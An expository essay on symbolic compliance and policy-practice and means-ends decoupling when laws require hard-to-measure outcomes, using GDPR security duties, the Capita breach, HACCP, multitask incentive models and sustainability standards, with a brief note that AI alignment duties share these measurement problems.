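# Symbolic compliance and decoupling when law requires unmeasurable organizational outcomes

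## Laws that require what cannot be measured

Symbolic compliance means adopting policies, roles or documents that signal attention to a law without changing the conduct that lawmakers wanted to change. Substantive compliance means changing that conduct, with or without the paperwork. Sociologists, lawyers and management scholars have studied the difference mostly where a law requires organizations to reach an outcome that nobody can reliably measure, such as fair treatment of employees, adequate privacy, effective financial controls or reasonable security. The same difficulty would arise with an alignment duty, which is an existing or proposed legal requirement that the goals and conduct of an artificial intelligence (AI) system match what its developers, its users or the law intend.

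### "Appropriate" security

Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), imposes a typical duty of this kind. It requires organizations that process personal data to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to secure it. They must weigh the state of the art, the cost, the purposes of the processing, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article gives examples, including encryption and a process for regularly testing whether the measures work, but sets no numerical limits, such as a tolerable number of breaches or a maximum time for answering an alarm.

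Courts may not infer from a data breach alone that an organization's protective measures were inappropriate, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Cybercrime* (2023). They must examine the measures concretely, and the organization must prove that they were appropriate. The case arose from an intrusion into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency, which the media reported in 2019. Data on millions of people appeared on the internet, and many of them sued. The case note *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes the ruling as the court's first judgment specifically on the GDPR's security requirements.

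The rule is sensible, since good defences sometimes fail and bad ones can go untested for years. But it makes compliance depend on the measures an organization takes rather than the outcome, so the organization needs evidence of those measures. The UK version of Article 32 lets a firm use an approved code of conduct or an approved certificate as a means of demonstrating compliance. A firm with a limited budget can hire people to answer alarms, or it can spend the money on policies, certificates and training records. Some spending both improves security and provides evidence of compliance, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell which purpose a firm's spending serves.

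Capita, a British outsourcing company with about 34,500 employees, had written security policies but still failed to protect the data it held. Hackers stole data on 6.6 million people from its systems in March 2023. The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), first proposed a fine of £45 million and settled for £14 million after Capita admitted liability, according to the ICO's *Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people* (2025). The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) lists seven Capita policies and standards on information and IT security. The team that watched for attacks also had a target of responding to 95% of high-priority alerts within one hour.

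On 22 March an employee's device downloaded a malicious file at 07:52, and the detection software raised a high-priority alert at 08:00. A person had to decide to isolate the device, and did so 58 hours later. The attacker took control of a powerful administrator account in little more than four hours. The ICO concluded that a response within the one-hour target, or even within four hours, would probably have contained the attack. The team missed this target for most high-priority alerts, meeting it for 26% in November 2022, 23% in December, 19% in January, 29% in February and 25% in March. It had one analyst per shift at the time of the attack.

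Capita objected that the target was internal and deliberately ambitious, that no regulation or contract imposed it, and that the ICO had exceeded its remit by commenting on it. The ICO replied that judging whether measures are appropriate includes judging how a firm implements them. It also compared the target with those of 16 similar services, which averaged a little over an hour. This comparison matters because firms held only to their own targets would be safest setting none.

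### Rules about technique, results and management

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Technology-based regulation intervenes when the firm acts, by prescribing equipment or steps. Performance-based regulation intervenes at the output stage. It might cap workers' exposure to a chemical and let the firm decide how to stay under the cap. Management-based regulation intervenes at the planning stage, by requiring the firm to identify its own hazards, choose and monitor its controls, and usually keep records that an inspector can read.

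The choice depends, in their analysis, on how much it costs the government to measure the output and on how alike the firms are. Where measurement is cheap, a performance rule lets each firm look for the cheapest way to achieve the result. Where firms are similar and their technology is stable, the government can work out one good technique and prescribe it. Management-based regulation is for problems where the government cannot tell good results from bad at a reasonable cost and no single technique would suit every firm, but each firm knows a good deal about its own plant and what could go wrong there.

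American meat inspection moved in this direction in the 1990s. Inspectors had traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, which does not reveal microbes. Laboratory tests do, but perishable meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture therefore required meat and poultry plants to adopt a system called hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP). A plant maps its process, lists the hazards, and picks the points at which it can remove or reduce them. It sets a limit for each point, checks that it stays within the limit, and records how it responded when it did not. Chemical safety is even harder to measure, because no laboratory test exists for safe handling and accidents are rare. The American rule on chemical accidents, adopted in 1992, covered more than 25,000 facilities and also relied on hazard analysis, written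 procedures and audits.

Article 32 of the GDPR fits this scheme imperfectly. It reads like a performance rule because it requires a level of security, but it does not define that level numerically. It leaves firms to assess the risk, choose measures and test them, which is close to management-based regulation.

The conditions that rule out the alternatives also make management-based rules hard to enforce. An inspector who cannot measure safety will struggle to say what good safety management is. Coglianese and Lazer point out that neither the firm nor the inspector may know which procedures for reducing toxic chemicals are "appropriate". More detailed rules would help the inspector, but firms would lose the flexibility that made the approach attractive.

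Their model of the firm's incentives shows where paper plans come from. Planning costs the firm $C_p$. A firm that does not plan expects a penalty $P_1$, and a firm that plans but does not carry out the plan expects a penalty $P_2$. Carrying out the plan has a payoff $M$, which is negative when the measures cost the firm more than they bring in. The options are then worth:

- no plan: $-P_1$
- a plan that stays on the shelf: $-C_p - P_2$
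- a plan that the firm carries out: $-C_p + M$

A firm that can foresee $M$ will therefore write a plan and shelve it whenever $M < -P_2$ and $C_p + P_2 < P_1$. Suppose, with invented figures, that planning costs 1, the expected penalty for having no plan is 10, the expected penalty for an idle plan is 2, and carrying the plan out loses the firm 5. Then having no plan costs 10, acting on a plan costs 6, and shelving it costs 3. Both expected penalties depend on the chance of detection. A missing plan is easy to detect, but an idle one is not if nobody can measure the result it was supposed to produce, so $P_2$ stays low in the cases where legislators turn to this kind of rule.

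In the full model, the firm learns $M$ only by planning. This is the best argument for requiring plans, because some firms will find savings they had never looked for. A Massachusetts law required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to carry them out, and in one survey about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer nevertheless suspect that firms most often lack sufficient reason either to plan or to implement, and that the government therefore has to enforce both.

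The early record of HACCP is mixed. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44, nearly always because the hazard analysis was incomplete. Another agency oversaw fish processors and could inspect them only once a year. In about half of those inspections, the product line selected was not running, so inspectors could only read the paperwork. Yet the prevalence of *Salmonella* in meat and poultry fell by roughly 10 to 60%, depending on the product, after the rule took effect, though these before-and-after figures do not control for other causes. Meat and poultry plants seem to have become cleaner even though many of their plans were defective, which is the opposite of symbolic compliance. On environmental protection, Coglianese and Nash concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*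 that such strategies can produce good results, but probably not large or reliable enough ones to serve as society's main approach.

### What "unmeasurable" covers

An outcome can be unmeasurable in different senses, and they call for different remedies.

Sometimes a firm can see a result that outsiders cannot. Before the breach, Capita had its monthly response figures, but the people whose pension records it held did not. Powers to demand data, or protection for whistleblowers, can help, but the firm keeps some of its advantage. Coglianese and Lazer observe that the expertise which lets a food company find a hidden hazard also lets it leave that hazard out of its plan if an inspector is unlikely to notice.

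In other cases the firm itself has no accepted measure. An employer can count hires and promotions by sex or race and still face a dispute about which comparison is right and how large a gap shows unfair treatment. Privacy is also hard to measure because people disagree about which uses of their data are acceptable. Forcing disclosure helps less in these cases because the firm has no agreed figure to disclose.

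The remaining difficulty is that some failures occur rarely, or appear years after the conduct that caused them, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. For example, a careful chemical plant with a 2% chance of a serious accident each year has a $0.98^{10}$, or about 82%, chance of going ten years without one. For a careless plant with a 4% chance each year, the figure is $0.96^{10}$, or about 66%. Ten clean years therefore raise the odds that a plant is the careful one by a factor of only about 1.2, even though the careless plant is twice as likely to have a serious accident in any year.

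Most of the duties that matter for symbolic compliance suffer from more than one of these troubles.

| Duty | Hidden from outsiders | No accepted measure | Visible rarely or late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Partly: employers hold the pay and promotion data | Yes: people dispute the right comparison | Partly: patterns can take years to emerge |
| Privacy | Yes: data moves inside the firm | Yes: people disagree about acceptable use | Often: misuse can follow collection by years |
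| Financial controls | Yes: outsiders see the accounts, not the checks behind them | Partly: standards exist, but applying them takes judgement | Yes: a weak control may do no damage until someone errs or cheats |
| Security | Yes: response times and known flaws stay internal | Partly: firms can measure pieces, but not overall security | Yes: a serious breach is a rare event |
| AI alignment | Largely: developers hold most test results and usage records | Yes: no agreed test establishes what a system's goals are | Yes: a failure may appear only in unusual situations or after release |

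Security is hard to measure mainly because of concealment and rarity, so better access to a firm's internal figures would help a great deal, as it did in the Capita investigation. Discrimination and privacy are hard to measure more because the standards are contested. Alignment has all of these difficulties to nearly the full extent, and organization scholars would call such a field opaque.

### Paper and practice

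Scholars use "decoupling" for a break between what an organization formally adopts and what follows from it. Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between the policy and what the organization's members do, as when Capita's staff met a one-hour target for about a quarter of alerts. Means-ends decoupling occurs when people carry out a policy in full but it does not produce the intended result. A firm might train every employee in security each year, as its policy requires, and find that they open malicious files as often as before. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue from a review of earlier research that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and consequential of the two, because outside pressure for accountability pushes firms to follow their policies. The distinction matters for enforcement because an auditor who compares conduct with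 policy can detect Capita's kind of failure but would find no fault with the training programme.

Both gaps can arise without anyone lying. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) drew on 359 interviews to study 17 multinational corporations, and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where units responded locally, without coordination, the gap could be intentional or could emerge without intent. Capita's handling of alerts looks more like muddling through than faking it. Its senior managers were worried about the security team's performance, someone made a case for more money in September 2022, and the company approved it in January 2023, two months before the attack. The administrator accounts are harder to excuse, because Capita had received at least three warnings about the weakness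 that let the attacker move through its network and had not fixed it.

A document can be both a symbol and a working tool, an ambiguity that goes back to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan's theory of formal structure. Capita told the ICO that its alert targets existed mainly to drive performance and to let its leaders track progress. A visitor may also see such targets as a sign that the firm takes alerts seriously, and in this case comparing Capita's performance with its targets exposed the failure. A HACCP plan may sit in a binder for the inspector, or workers may use it to decide when to stop the line. An observer can't tell which from the text alone and has to find out who uses the plan and what they do when practice falls short.

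Some legal settings make the symbolic use more likely. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights law, and *Let's Talk* (2019), a review of the book, applies her argument to financial regulation. The review identifies three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries, meaning the lawyers and other agents who work for the regulated firms. These factors plausibly reinforce one another. When a law is ambiguous, firms need someone to interpret their duties. Intermediaries supply an interpretation and spread it among their clients, and without an outcome measure nobody can easily show that it fails. Powerful firms can thus shape a law after it is enacted as well as lobby beforehand. Edelman called the process by which regulated organizations' practices come to define what the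 law requires of them legal endogeneity. Article 32's central term is ambiguous, the article has no outcome measure, and its provision for approved codes and certificates gives intermediaries a place in the law itself.

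## Why firms answer a vague duty with documents and roles

Coglianese and Lazer's model explains why a firm might shelve a plan that the law obliged it to write. It doesn't explain why firms also appoint officers, open departments and write policies that no statute mentions, or why outsiders so often accept these as signs of good conduct. Sociologists have answered that firms copy the appearance of a proper organization, and that everyone involved has reasons not to check whether their practice matches it. Economists have answered that people shift their effort towards whatever someone can measure. Both answers predict good paperwork and doubtful practice, but they differ over who knows this and what inspection would do about it.

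### Structure as a display

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why modern organizations have so much formal structure, such as charts, job titles and procedures, when it controls work so loosely. According to conventional theory, organizations have these structures because they coordinate work efficiently. Yet researchers who studied actual workplaces kept finding that people broke the rules and left decisions unimplemented.

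Meyer and Rowan argue that laws, professions, public opinion and the courts' definitions of negligence define certain arrangements as the proper way to pursue a purpose. They call these arrangements rationalized myths because they look like technical solutions and people take them for granted without checking their effects. A myth in this sense can be true. A safety department may well prevent accidents, but a large company needs one even if it doesn't. No Smoking signs help an owner avoid a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces them. Econometric forecasts that nobody reads or believes can reassure investors and, after a failure, help managers show that they followed prudent procedures.

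An organization that adopts the expected structures gains legitimacy, which brings funding, credit and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures make it more efficient. An organization that omits them or invents its own lacks a ready justification for how it operates and is more exposed to claims of negligence. Under a vague law, a firm with an unusual but effective way of protecting privacy therefore has more to explain than a firm with a conventional privacy officer and policy.

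Structures chosen for outside approval often fit the work badly, because they follow general rules that may not suit particular cases and because different outsiders want incompatible things. Meyer and Rowan consider four responses and find a drawback in each. An organization can refuse the requirements, which loses it support, or follow them rigidly by cutting itself off from outsiders, which leaves it unable to deal with those outsiders. It can admit that its structure does not match its work, which destroys the legitimacy it sought. Or it can promise reform, which concedes that the present structure is wrong.

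The more stable solution is to decouple the structure from the work, so that the structure stays in place while the work varies. Managers hand the work to professionals and do not supervise them closely. Goals become vague; in Meyer and Rowan's example, "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients". Data on results also become scarce.

They describe a "logic of confidence and good faith" that takes the place of inspection. Members assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, keep a tactful distance and overlook anomalies. An inspection would signal distrust and might uncover something embarrassing, so organizations inspect rarely and ceremonially. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies, trustees and governments cooperate by accepting credentials at face value, because that is a more stable arrangement than checking.

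Schools were the original case. In an earlier paper, *Notes on the Structure of Educational Organizations* (1975), Meyer and Rowan observed that American schools had little control over instruction, supposedly their central activity, and that no teaching method had agreed effectiveness. The school system was nevertheless very stable. Schools were strict about categories instead, and had to follow rules on who counted as a qualified teacher or a student and what counted as a subject. Labaree (2023), in *Educational Organizations as Loosely-Coupled Systems*, recalls what Meyer and Rowan called the schooling rule, under which education takes place when a certified teacher covers a standard topic with a registered student at an accredited school. The rule doesn't mention what the student learned. Districts kept their support by keeping these categories in order. Inspecting teaching closely would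 have documented differences between classrooms that a district had no agreed way to reduce.

Cars are different because customers and governments can inspect each one. Meyer and Rowan therefore place organizations on a continuum, from producers whose output others can easily evaluate to institutions that survive by conforming. They warn against treating an organization's place on it as a technical fact. American schools once provided fairly specific training under strict tests of efficiency, they note, and later offered a vaguer service that people judged by certification. An outcome can therefore become harder to measure because the people concerned stop trying to define it, so legislators who assume that a duty's outcome can never be measured may be giving up too early.

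Firms can do all of this in good faith. People who commit to the facade also commit to making things work behind it, often through informal coordination that the rules do not allow for. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent", and they take no position on whether decoupled organizations serve society well or badly. Decoupling also need not last, and the sociologist András Tilcsik has studied how it decays.

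### Effort follows measurement

Economists can get to a similar place without myths or tact. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) study an employer, the "principal", who wants several things from a worker, the "agent", and can measure only some of them. Their running example is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Let $t_1$ be a teacher's effort on basic skills, which tests measure with some error, and $t_2$ the effort on higher-order thinking, which no test captures. The teacher bears a private cost $C(t_1,t_2)$, and the school gains $B(t_1,t_2)$. If pay rises in proportion to the test result, and the teacher would put some effort into both tasks, the best rate of reward is

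$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of a little more effort on each task, $r$ is the teacher's aversion to risk, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring as the teacher does more of it.

The important term is $C_{12}$, which measures how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other. If the tasks compete for the same hours, $C_{12}$ is positive and the best reward falls. If the untested skills are also valuable enough, the best reward is zero or negative, even when the test is perfectly accurate. If the tasks support each other, $C_{12}$ is negative, and rewarding the tested skill promotes the untested one too. Cheating is another problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in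 1989 gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

Holmstrom and Milgrom reach a starker result for home repairs. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not care, courtesy or good advice. Suppose the job is worthless without some of these, and the contractor finds an hour of either kind of effort equally burdensome. Any bonus for punctuality then leads the contractor to put all their effort into finishing on time, so the best contract is a flat fee, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. They use this to explain why deadline clauses are rare in home remodelling but common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and monitor quality.

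The model is about contracts, but it also applies to regulation if we treat the regulator as the principal, the firm as the agent, documents as the measured task and the outcome as the unmeasured one. Whether a duty to produce documents backfires depends on $C_{12}$. A security team that spends its week filling in questionnaires has less time to fix known flaws. But engineers who have analysed their own plant's hazards may find them easier to remove, which would fit the Massachusetts experience with plans to reduce toxic chemicals. A template bought from a consultant does not make the real work easier, but if the law accepts either document, firms will probably submit more templates than analyses of their own.

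### Do managers know?

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the agent knows exactly where the effort went, and the principal foresees the shift in effort and weakens the reward to limit it, so neither is fooled. Meyer and Rowan instead describe people who assume that things are as they seem and avoid finding out otherwise. Their account makes it easier to understand why real governments readily accept documents, since a legislature that reasoned like Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal would be wary of rewarding them at all.

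Later research on schools gives some idea of what managers know. Researchers asked principals to rate their teachers in confidence and compared the answers with the official evaluations. According to *How principals can change the culture around teacher evaluations*, from the National Council on Teacher Quality, an American policy group, the principals officially gave a low rating to fewer than 1% of teachers on any standard except professionalism, but in confidence they gave one to about 20%. The official ratings were still somewhat informative. *Do Principals Really Think All Teachers are Effective?*, the researchers' article in Education Next, reports that they correlated at 0.55 with the confidential ratings and predicted teachers' effects on student achievement about as well.

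These principals knew that the record was too generous. Their reasons, as Education Week (2017) reported them, fit both theories. They wanted to stay on good terms with their teachers, which is close to Meyer and Rowan's point about tact. They also had an incentive not to document poor performance, because they were short of time and, according to a former principal, documenting it takes a lot of time. But the findings do not show what principals knew in the 1970s. Rigby et al. write that schools long shielded teachers from their leaders' feedback, and that people have expected principals to attend to classroom teaching only in recent decades. The later principals may have known more because they had started paying attention to teaching.

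Evidence from large companies also suggests that knowledge matters. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studied share buyback programmes at 412 large and medium-sized American firms. Investors were pressing managers to show that they served shareholders, and the firms adopted 544 programmes between September 1986 and December 1990, up from 148 in the previous five years. A programme states how many shares the firm may buy back but not when, so a firm can announce one and buy nothing. Westphal and Zajac measured implementation as the proportion of the authorized amount that a firm bought in a year.

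Firms decoupled more when the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac measured this power by the chief executive's tenure relative to the directors', the proportion of directors who had joined after the chief executive, whether the chief executive also chaired the board, and how much stock the directors owned. Firms were also more likely to decouple when their leaders had reason to know that it was possible, either from the firm's own past or through directors who sat on other boards. This pattern is hard to explain if the decoupling was unintentional, although it rests on statistical associations rather than on what executives said they knew.

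Westphal and Zajac's earlier paper, *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (1994), examined plans meant to tie chief executives' pay to shareholders' interests. Firms granted no shares under 54% of the plans. Early adopters were more often serious about the plans, while later ones may have adopted them for legitimacy. This timing supports Meyer and Rowan's explanation, since a practice has to become common before firms need it to look respectable. However, the effect of powerful chief executives fits the economists' explanation better, because those executives had the most to lose if the plans were actually implemented.

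Neither practice was a response to a vague law, and both outcomes could be measured. But measurement does little good if the people who rely on a promise have no reason to check it. Anyone could have compared the number of shares a firm bought with the number it had announced. Yet share prices rose on the announcements, and financial researchers at the time did not consider that firms might not follow through.

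Crilly and colleagues' interviews suggest when each account applies. They matched firms in the same industry into pairs or trios, each with at least one firm that carried out its social responsibility policies and one that mostly did not. They found that where outsiders knew much less than managers about a firm's practices, managers acted deliberately, according to how they saw their interests. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, firms responded without a plan, and the response depended on how far managers agreed in reading the situation. If this carries over to law, deliberate pretence should be more common in security, where the main problem is concealment, and muddle more common in privacy and discrimination, where people dispute the standard. This is only a tendency, as Capita's well-meant but ineffective handling of its alerts shows.

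The accounts also differ on inspection. In the economic model, a more accurate measure can only help. Meyer and Rowan expect inspection to lower morale and confidence, which weakens the informal effort that had been getting the work done, and they expect organizations to turn any new inspection into another ceremony. The accounts also differ on the purpose of a separate compliance department. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, so that strong rewards for the easily measured tasks do not distract from the others. On that reasoning, a compliance office that handles the forms protects the engineers' time. Meyer and Rowan would see a unit that keeps outsiders away from the engineers. Both can be true of the same office, and telling which matters more would require evidence about whether the office's findings ever change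 the engineers' work.

### What a larger fine can and cannot do

Even if managers do calculate the costs and benefits of complying, a heavier penalty can fall short as a remedy. The following model, an original illustration with invented figures, shows why.

A firm has already paid for the documents that a law seems to call for. It can stop there, or it can spend an extra amount $c$ on substantive compliance, or "substance" for short. Either way, it may later face a sanction $F$. The probability is $p_D$ if it has documents only and $p_S$ if it has documents and substance. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm that carries out its plan pays no penalty. Here it sometimes does, because an investigator cannot always tell bad luck from neglect. The expected costs are:

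- documents only: $p_D F$
- documents and substance: $c + p_S F$

Substance therefore pays only if

$$(p_D - p_S)\,F > c$$

Suppose $c$ is 10 million and $F$ is 100 million. If $p_D = 0.30$ and $p_S = 0.05$, substantive compliance reduces the expected sanction by 25 million. That is more than it costs, so the firm chooses it.

Now suppose the regulator can barely tell the two kinds of firm apart, so that $p_D = 0.12$ and $p_S = 0.10$. Substance now saves the firm only 2 million in expected sanctions, so the firm stops at documents. For fines alone to make substance worthwhile, $F$ would have to exceed $10/0.02$, or 500 million. At that level, a firm that complied in substance would still expect to lose 50 million in sanctions, on top of the 10 million it spent.

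| $p_D$ | $p_S$ | Fine above which substance pays | Expected sanction on the substantive firm at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 40 million | 2 million |
| 0.12 | 0.10 | 500 million | 50 million |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | 500 million | 200 million |
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 100 million | 2 million |

In the third row, the regulator punishes far more firms but is no better at choosing which ones. The necessary fine stays at 500 million, and the burden on substantive firms quadruples. In the last row, the regulator catches no more paper compliers than in the second row but clears most of the substantive firms, and that alone cuts the necessary fine to a fifth.

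The general formula for the last column is $c/(p_D/p_S - 1)$. The burden on firms that do the real work therefore depends on how many times more likely a sanction is for a firm with only documents than for one of them. In the second row that ratio is 1.2, which makes a sanction no better as evidence than the ten accident-free years at the chemical plant in the earlier example.

The multitask model implies another drawback of very large fines, which is that they make paperwork more valuable to the firm even though they are meant to encourage real compliance. Suppose a thicker file of policies and certificates would lower a firm's chance of a sanction by one percentage point, whether or not its practices changed. That file would be worth 1 million to the firm if the fine were 100 million, and 5 million if the fine were 500 million.

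Larger fines are therefore a poor substitute for better measurement, though they can work well alongside it. With the probabilities in the first row, a fine of 30 million is too small to change the firm's conduct, but 50 million is enough. A regulator that has Capita's monthly response figures is closer to the first row than one that has only the policies.

### Pride, reputation and self-interest

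The calculation leaves out reasons for doing the work other than avoiding sanctions. Many security engineers want their systems to be secure and would be ashamed of a breach. Let $b$ be the value that the firm or its staff place on substance for its own sake. The condition becomes $(p_D - p_S)F + b > c$, so in the second row, with a fine of 100 million, any $b$ above 8 million is enough.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument for flat pay depends on motives like these. Unlike most earlier modellers, they assume that people enjoy working up to some limit, so employees on a fixed wage will still make an effort, which the employer can direct. If a contractor did nothing without a bonus, a flat fee would produce no repairs. Heavy rewards for documents could therefore do real damage in a workforce with professional pride, by pulling people away from work they would have done anyway, but leaving the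 unmeasured task to goodwill achieves little where that pride is missing.

Reputation is a weaker safeguard than it seems because it works like a bigger fine and is subject to the same errors. If a public sanction also costs the firm $R$ in lost customers, the condition becomes $(p_D - p_S)(F + R) > c$. Customers who cannot tell a firm that complies in substance from one that complies only on paper will punish and reward the wrong firms. Westphal and Zajac report from their earlier research that the stock market made this mistake with incentive plans, welcoming plans that firms never used as well as plans that they did. A firm that gets away with an unused plan once has reason to expect that it will again.

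Some firms also want the outcome for business reasons, and their executives may see outside pressure as an opportunity. Crilly and colleagues argue that such firms benefit from letting outsiders see more, for instance through close collaboration or meaningful third-party certification, because concealment by other firms makes partners suspicious of everyone. This could help a regulator, who can infer more from a firm's failure to provide good evidence when other firms volunteer it. But a firm's own interest extends only to the harm it suffers itself. A breach is expensive for the company that suffers it, whereas much of the harm from misused data or unfair promotion falls on people who may never learn what caused it.

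The model also treats the firm as a single decision-maker who weighs costs and risks. The chief executives who left buyback programmes unused were protecting their own discretion over cash, sometimes at their shareholders' expense, so the relevant $c$ was their cost, not the company's. In a firm that deals with problems as they arise, without a deliberate plan, nobody may have estimated $p_D$, and raising $F$ does little until someone has the authority and the budget to respond. A firm that willingly spends the 10 million may still spend it on controls that do not work, which is known as means-ends decoupling, and $p_S$ then stays high.

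## When firms follow the rules and the goal is still missed

Bromley and Powell attribute the spread of means-ends decoupling to outside scrutiny, which they say has closed many gaps between policy and practice without ensuring that the practices work. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, they point to the growing influence of management science and outside pressure on more and more subjects, from protecting nature to staff morale. Meyer and Rowan's schools could leave policies unused because outsiders trusted them. This is harder for an organization that answers to auditors, funders and rating services, so it carries out its policies, including those whose effects nobody can establish.

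Bromley and Powell expect this to make the organization's internal structure more complex, keep it in perpetual reform, and draw resources away from its core goals. The accounting scholar Michael Power described how organizations add such structure, setting up audit committees and appointing audit officers mainly to manage audits. The audits take place, but they may have little to do with the organization's main work. Reform continues because, if nobody can tell whether the last programme worked, no result can justify stopping and the next programme always looks worth trying.

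American charities show both kinds of gap. For *Decoupling revisited*, Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012) interviewed the leaders of 200 randomly chosen charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which 93 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. Some charities never put their plans into practice. Others planned routinely but struggled to connect the planning with their priorities, which Bromley and colleagues call symbolic implementation. They apply the same idea to a company's recycling scheme, which can run well but do little for the company's main purpose. For a law, however, the relevant goal is the legislature's, so a bank's recycling scheme succeeds if the waste gets recycled, even if the scheme does nothing for the bank.

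The claim that scrutiny has closed the older gap is too strong. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of nonprofits in a large American metropolitan area with five million words from their websites. Evaluation and professional staff kept organizations from embellishing their management practices in public. But mismatches remained frequent, and ratings created new ones because they led some organizations to play down practices they had. Both sources were the organizations' own statements, so the comparison cannot detect a practice that an organization claims in both but does not carry out. Capita's late responses to alerts show that policies can still go unfollowed.

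### Why some fields are opaque

In *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, Wijen (2014) argues that closing the gap between rules and practice can widen the gap between practice and goals. He calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what organizations do, link it to results, and measure those results. His examples are voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade. Shoppers rely on these standards' labels because they can't tell from looking at a banana how its producer treated workers and the environment.

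In his account, opacity has three sources. The first is causal complexity. Many factors affect one another, and results feed back into their own causes, so a firm that learns by trial and error cannot tell which of its changes mattered. The second is practice multiplicity. Organizations in different places do many different things, so a firm that learns by imitation may copy the wrong one. The third is behavioural invisibility. A remote farm or an obscure supplier can pretend to comply because nobody is watching.

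These conditions create three barriers to compliance. Complexity and variety limit attention and knowledge, so even willing firms do not notice everything that matters or know what to do about it. Invisibility weakens motivation, since a firm can benefit from the label without paying for the changes.

People who write standards have a remedy for each barrier. Concrete, uniform rules direct attention. To promote social equity, for example, Fairtrade requires training, safe working conditions, freedom of association and a ban on child labour, among other things. Strong incentives motivate firms to comply. African exporters certified under GlobalGAP, a farming standard, earned significantly more from exports than uncertified ones. But a valuable label also attracts firms that want to fake compliance, so the incentives have to include inspections and the threat of losing the label. The Fair Labor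 Association, for example, sends outside auditors on unannounced visits to large, high-risk clothing and footwear producers. Shared "best practices" give firms the knowledge they lack, as when the UTZ coffee standard gives farmers technical advice. Shared practices also make inspection easier, because every farm should be doing roughly the same things.

### The trade-off

Each remedy works by reducing variation, which causes trouble when the problem itself varies. A uniform rule leads firms to focus on the items it lists and pay less attention to their side effects. A best practice developed in one climate or economy may fail in another. A firm that knows a better local method gains nothing from using it and may lose its certificate.

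Wijen's trade-off is therefore that, in a highly opaque field, the measures that make firms more likely to comply also make compliance less likely to achieve the goal, and relaxing those measures has the opposite effects. A firm can still have wide gaps of both kinds at once, because the trade-off is between the remedies for them.

His example is child labour on cocoa farms. Fairtrade's stated mission includes helping disadvantaged producers combat poverty. Its inspectors cannot watch thousands of scattered smallholdings, and a duty to "treat children well" would give them little to check. A categorical ban on child labour is clear and comparatively easy to inspect. But if a very poor family obeys the ban, it loses the child's work, its income falls, and it may no longer be able to pay for school. The farm then passes its inspection even though the family is poorer and the child is no better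 educated.

Small farmers described this risk to the Forum of African Investigative Reporters, whose 2012 investigation Wijen quotes. The reporters also wrote that Fairtrade's insistence on cooperatives had worsened exploitation by established cocoa bosses. The investigation was openly hostile, with "rip-off" in its title, and farmers' accounts of a risk can't substitute for measurements of income or schooling before and after the ban. The case shows how a well-enforced rule could defeat its purpose, but it doesn't establish that the ban did more harm than good.

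Wijen suggests that a better rule for a desperately poor region might limit children's hours and tasks and require the employer to provide schooling of a minimum amount and quality. But such a rule is harder to enforce and easier to evade. An unannounced visitor can see a child carrying cocoa pods but cannot see how many hours the child worked that week, and judging a school takes longer than an inspection.

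### Three ways to soften it

Wijen thinks standard-setters can reduce the trade-off but not eliminate it. He first suggests designing rules with the whole system in mind. Before adopting a rule, they would map who and what it affects, run simulations or write scenarios, and drop the rule if its side effects would seriously undermine the goal. This might reveal, for example, that expensive certification shuts out the small producers a standard is supposed to help. But a simulation is only as good as its causal assumptions, and causal knowledge is scarce in opaque fields, so simulations will catch foreseeable problems better than unexpected ones.

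Wijen also recommends choosing and training adopters so that they take on the goal as their own. A standard-setter can screen applicants, teach them the standard's purpose and let them learn from one another, for instance in farmers' clubs. It can then give firms that share the goal fewer rules and more discretion. Wijen admits that purely self-interested adopters will not come to share the goal. Legislators cannot screen firms in this way, because a statute normally binds the reluctant as well as the willing.

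Finally, a standard can combine a few universal principles with niche rules for particular settings. Small, data-poor fisheries in developing countries need a different standard from the large, data-rich ones that the Marine Stewardship Council certifies. Starbucks and Conservation International used field experiments in developing countries to find farming practices that worked locally before building them into a coffee standard. But every additional category gives firms a reason to argue that they belong in the most lenient one.

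### An objection and a reply

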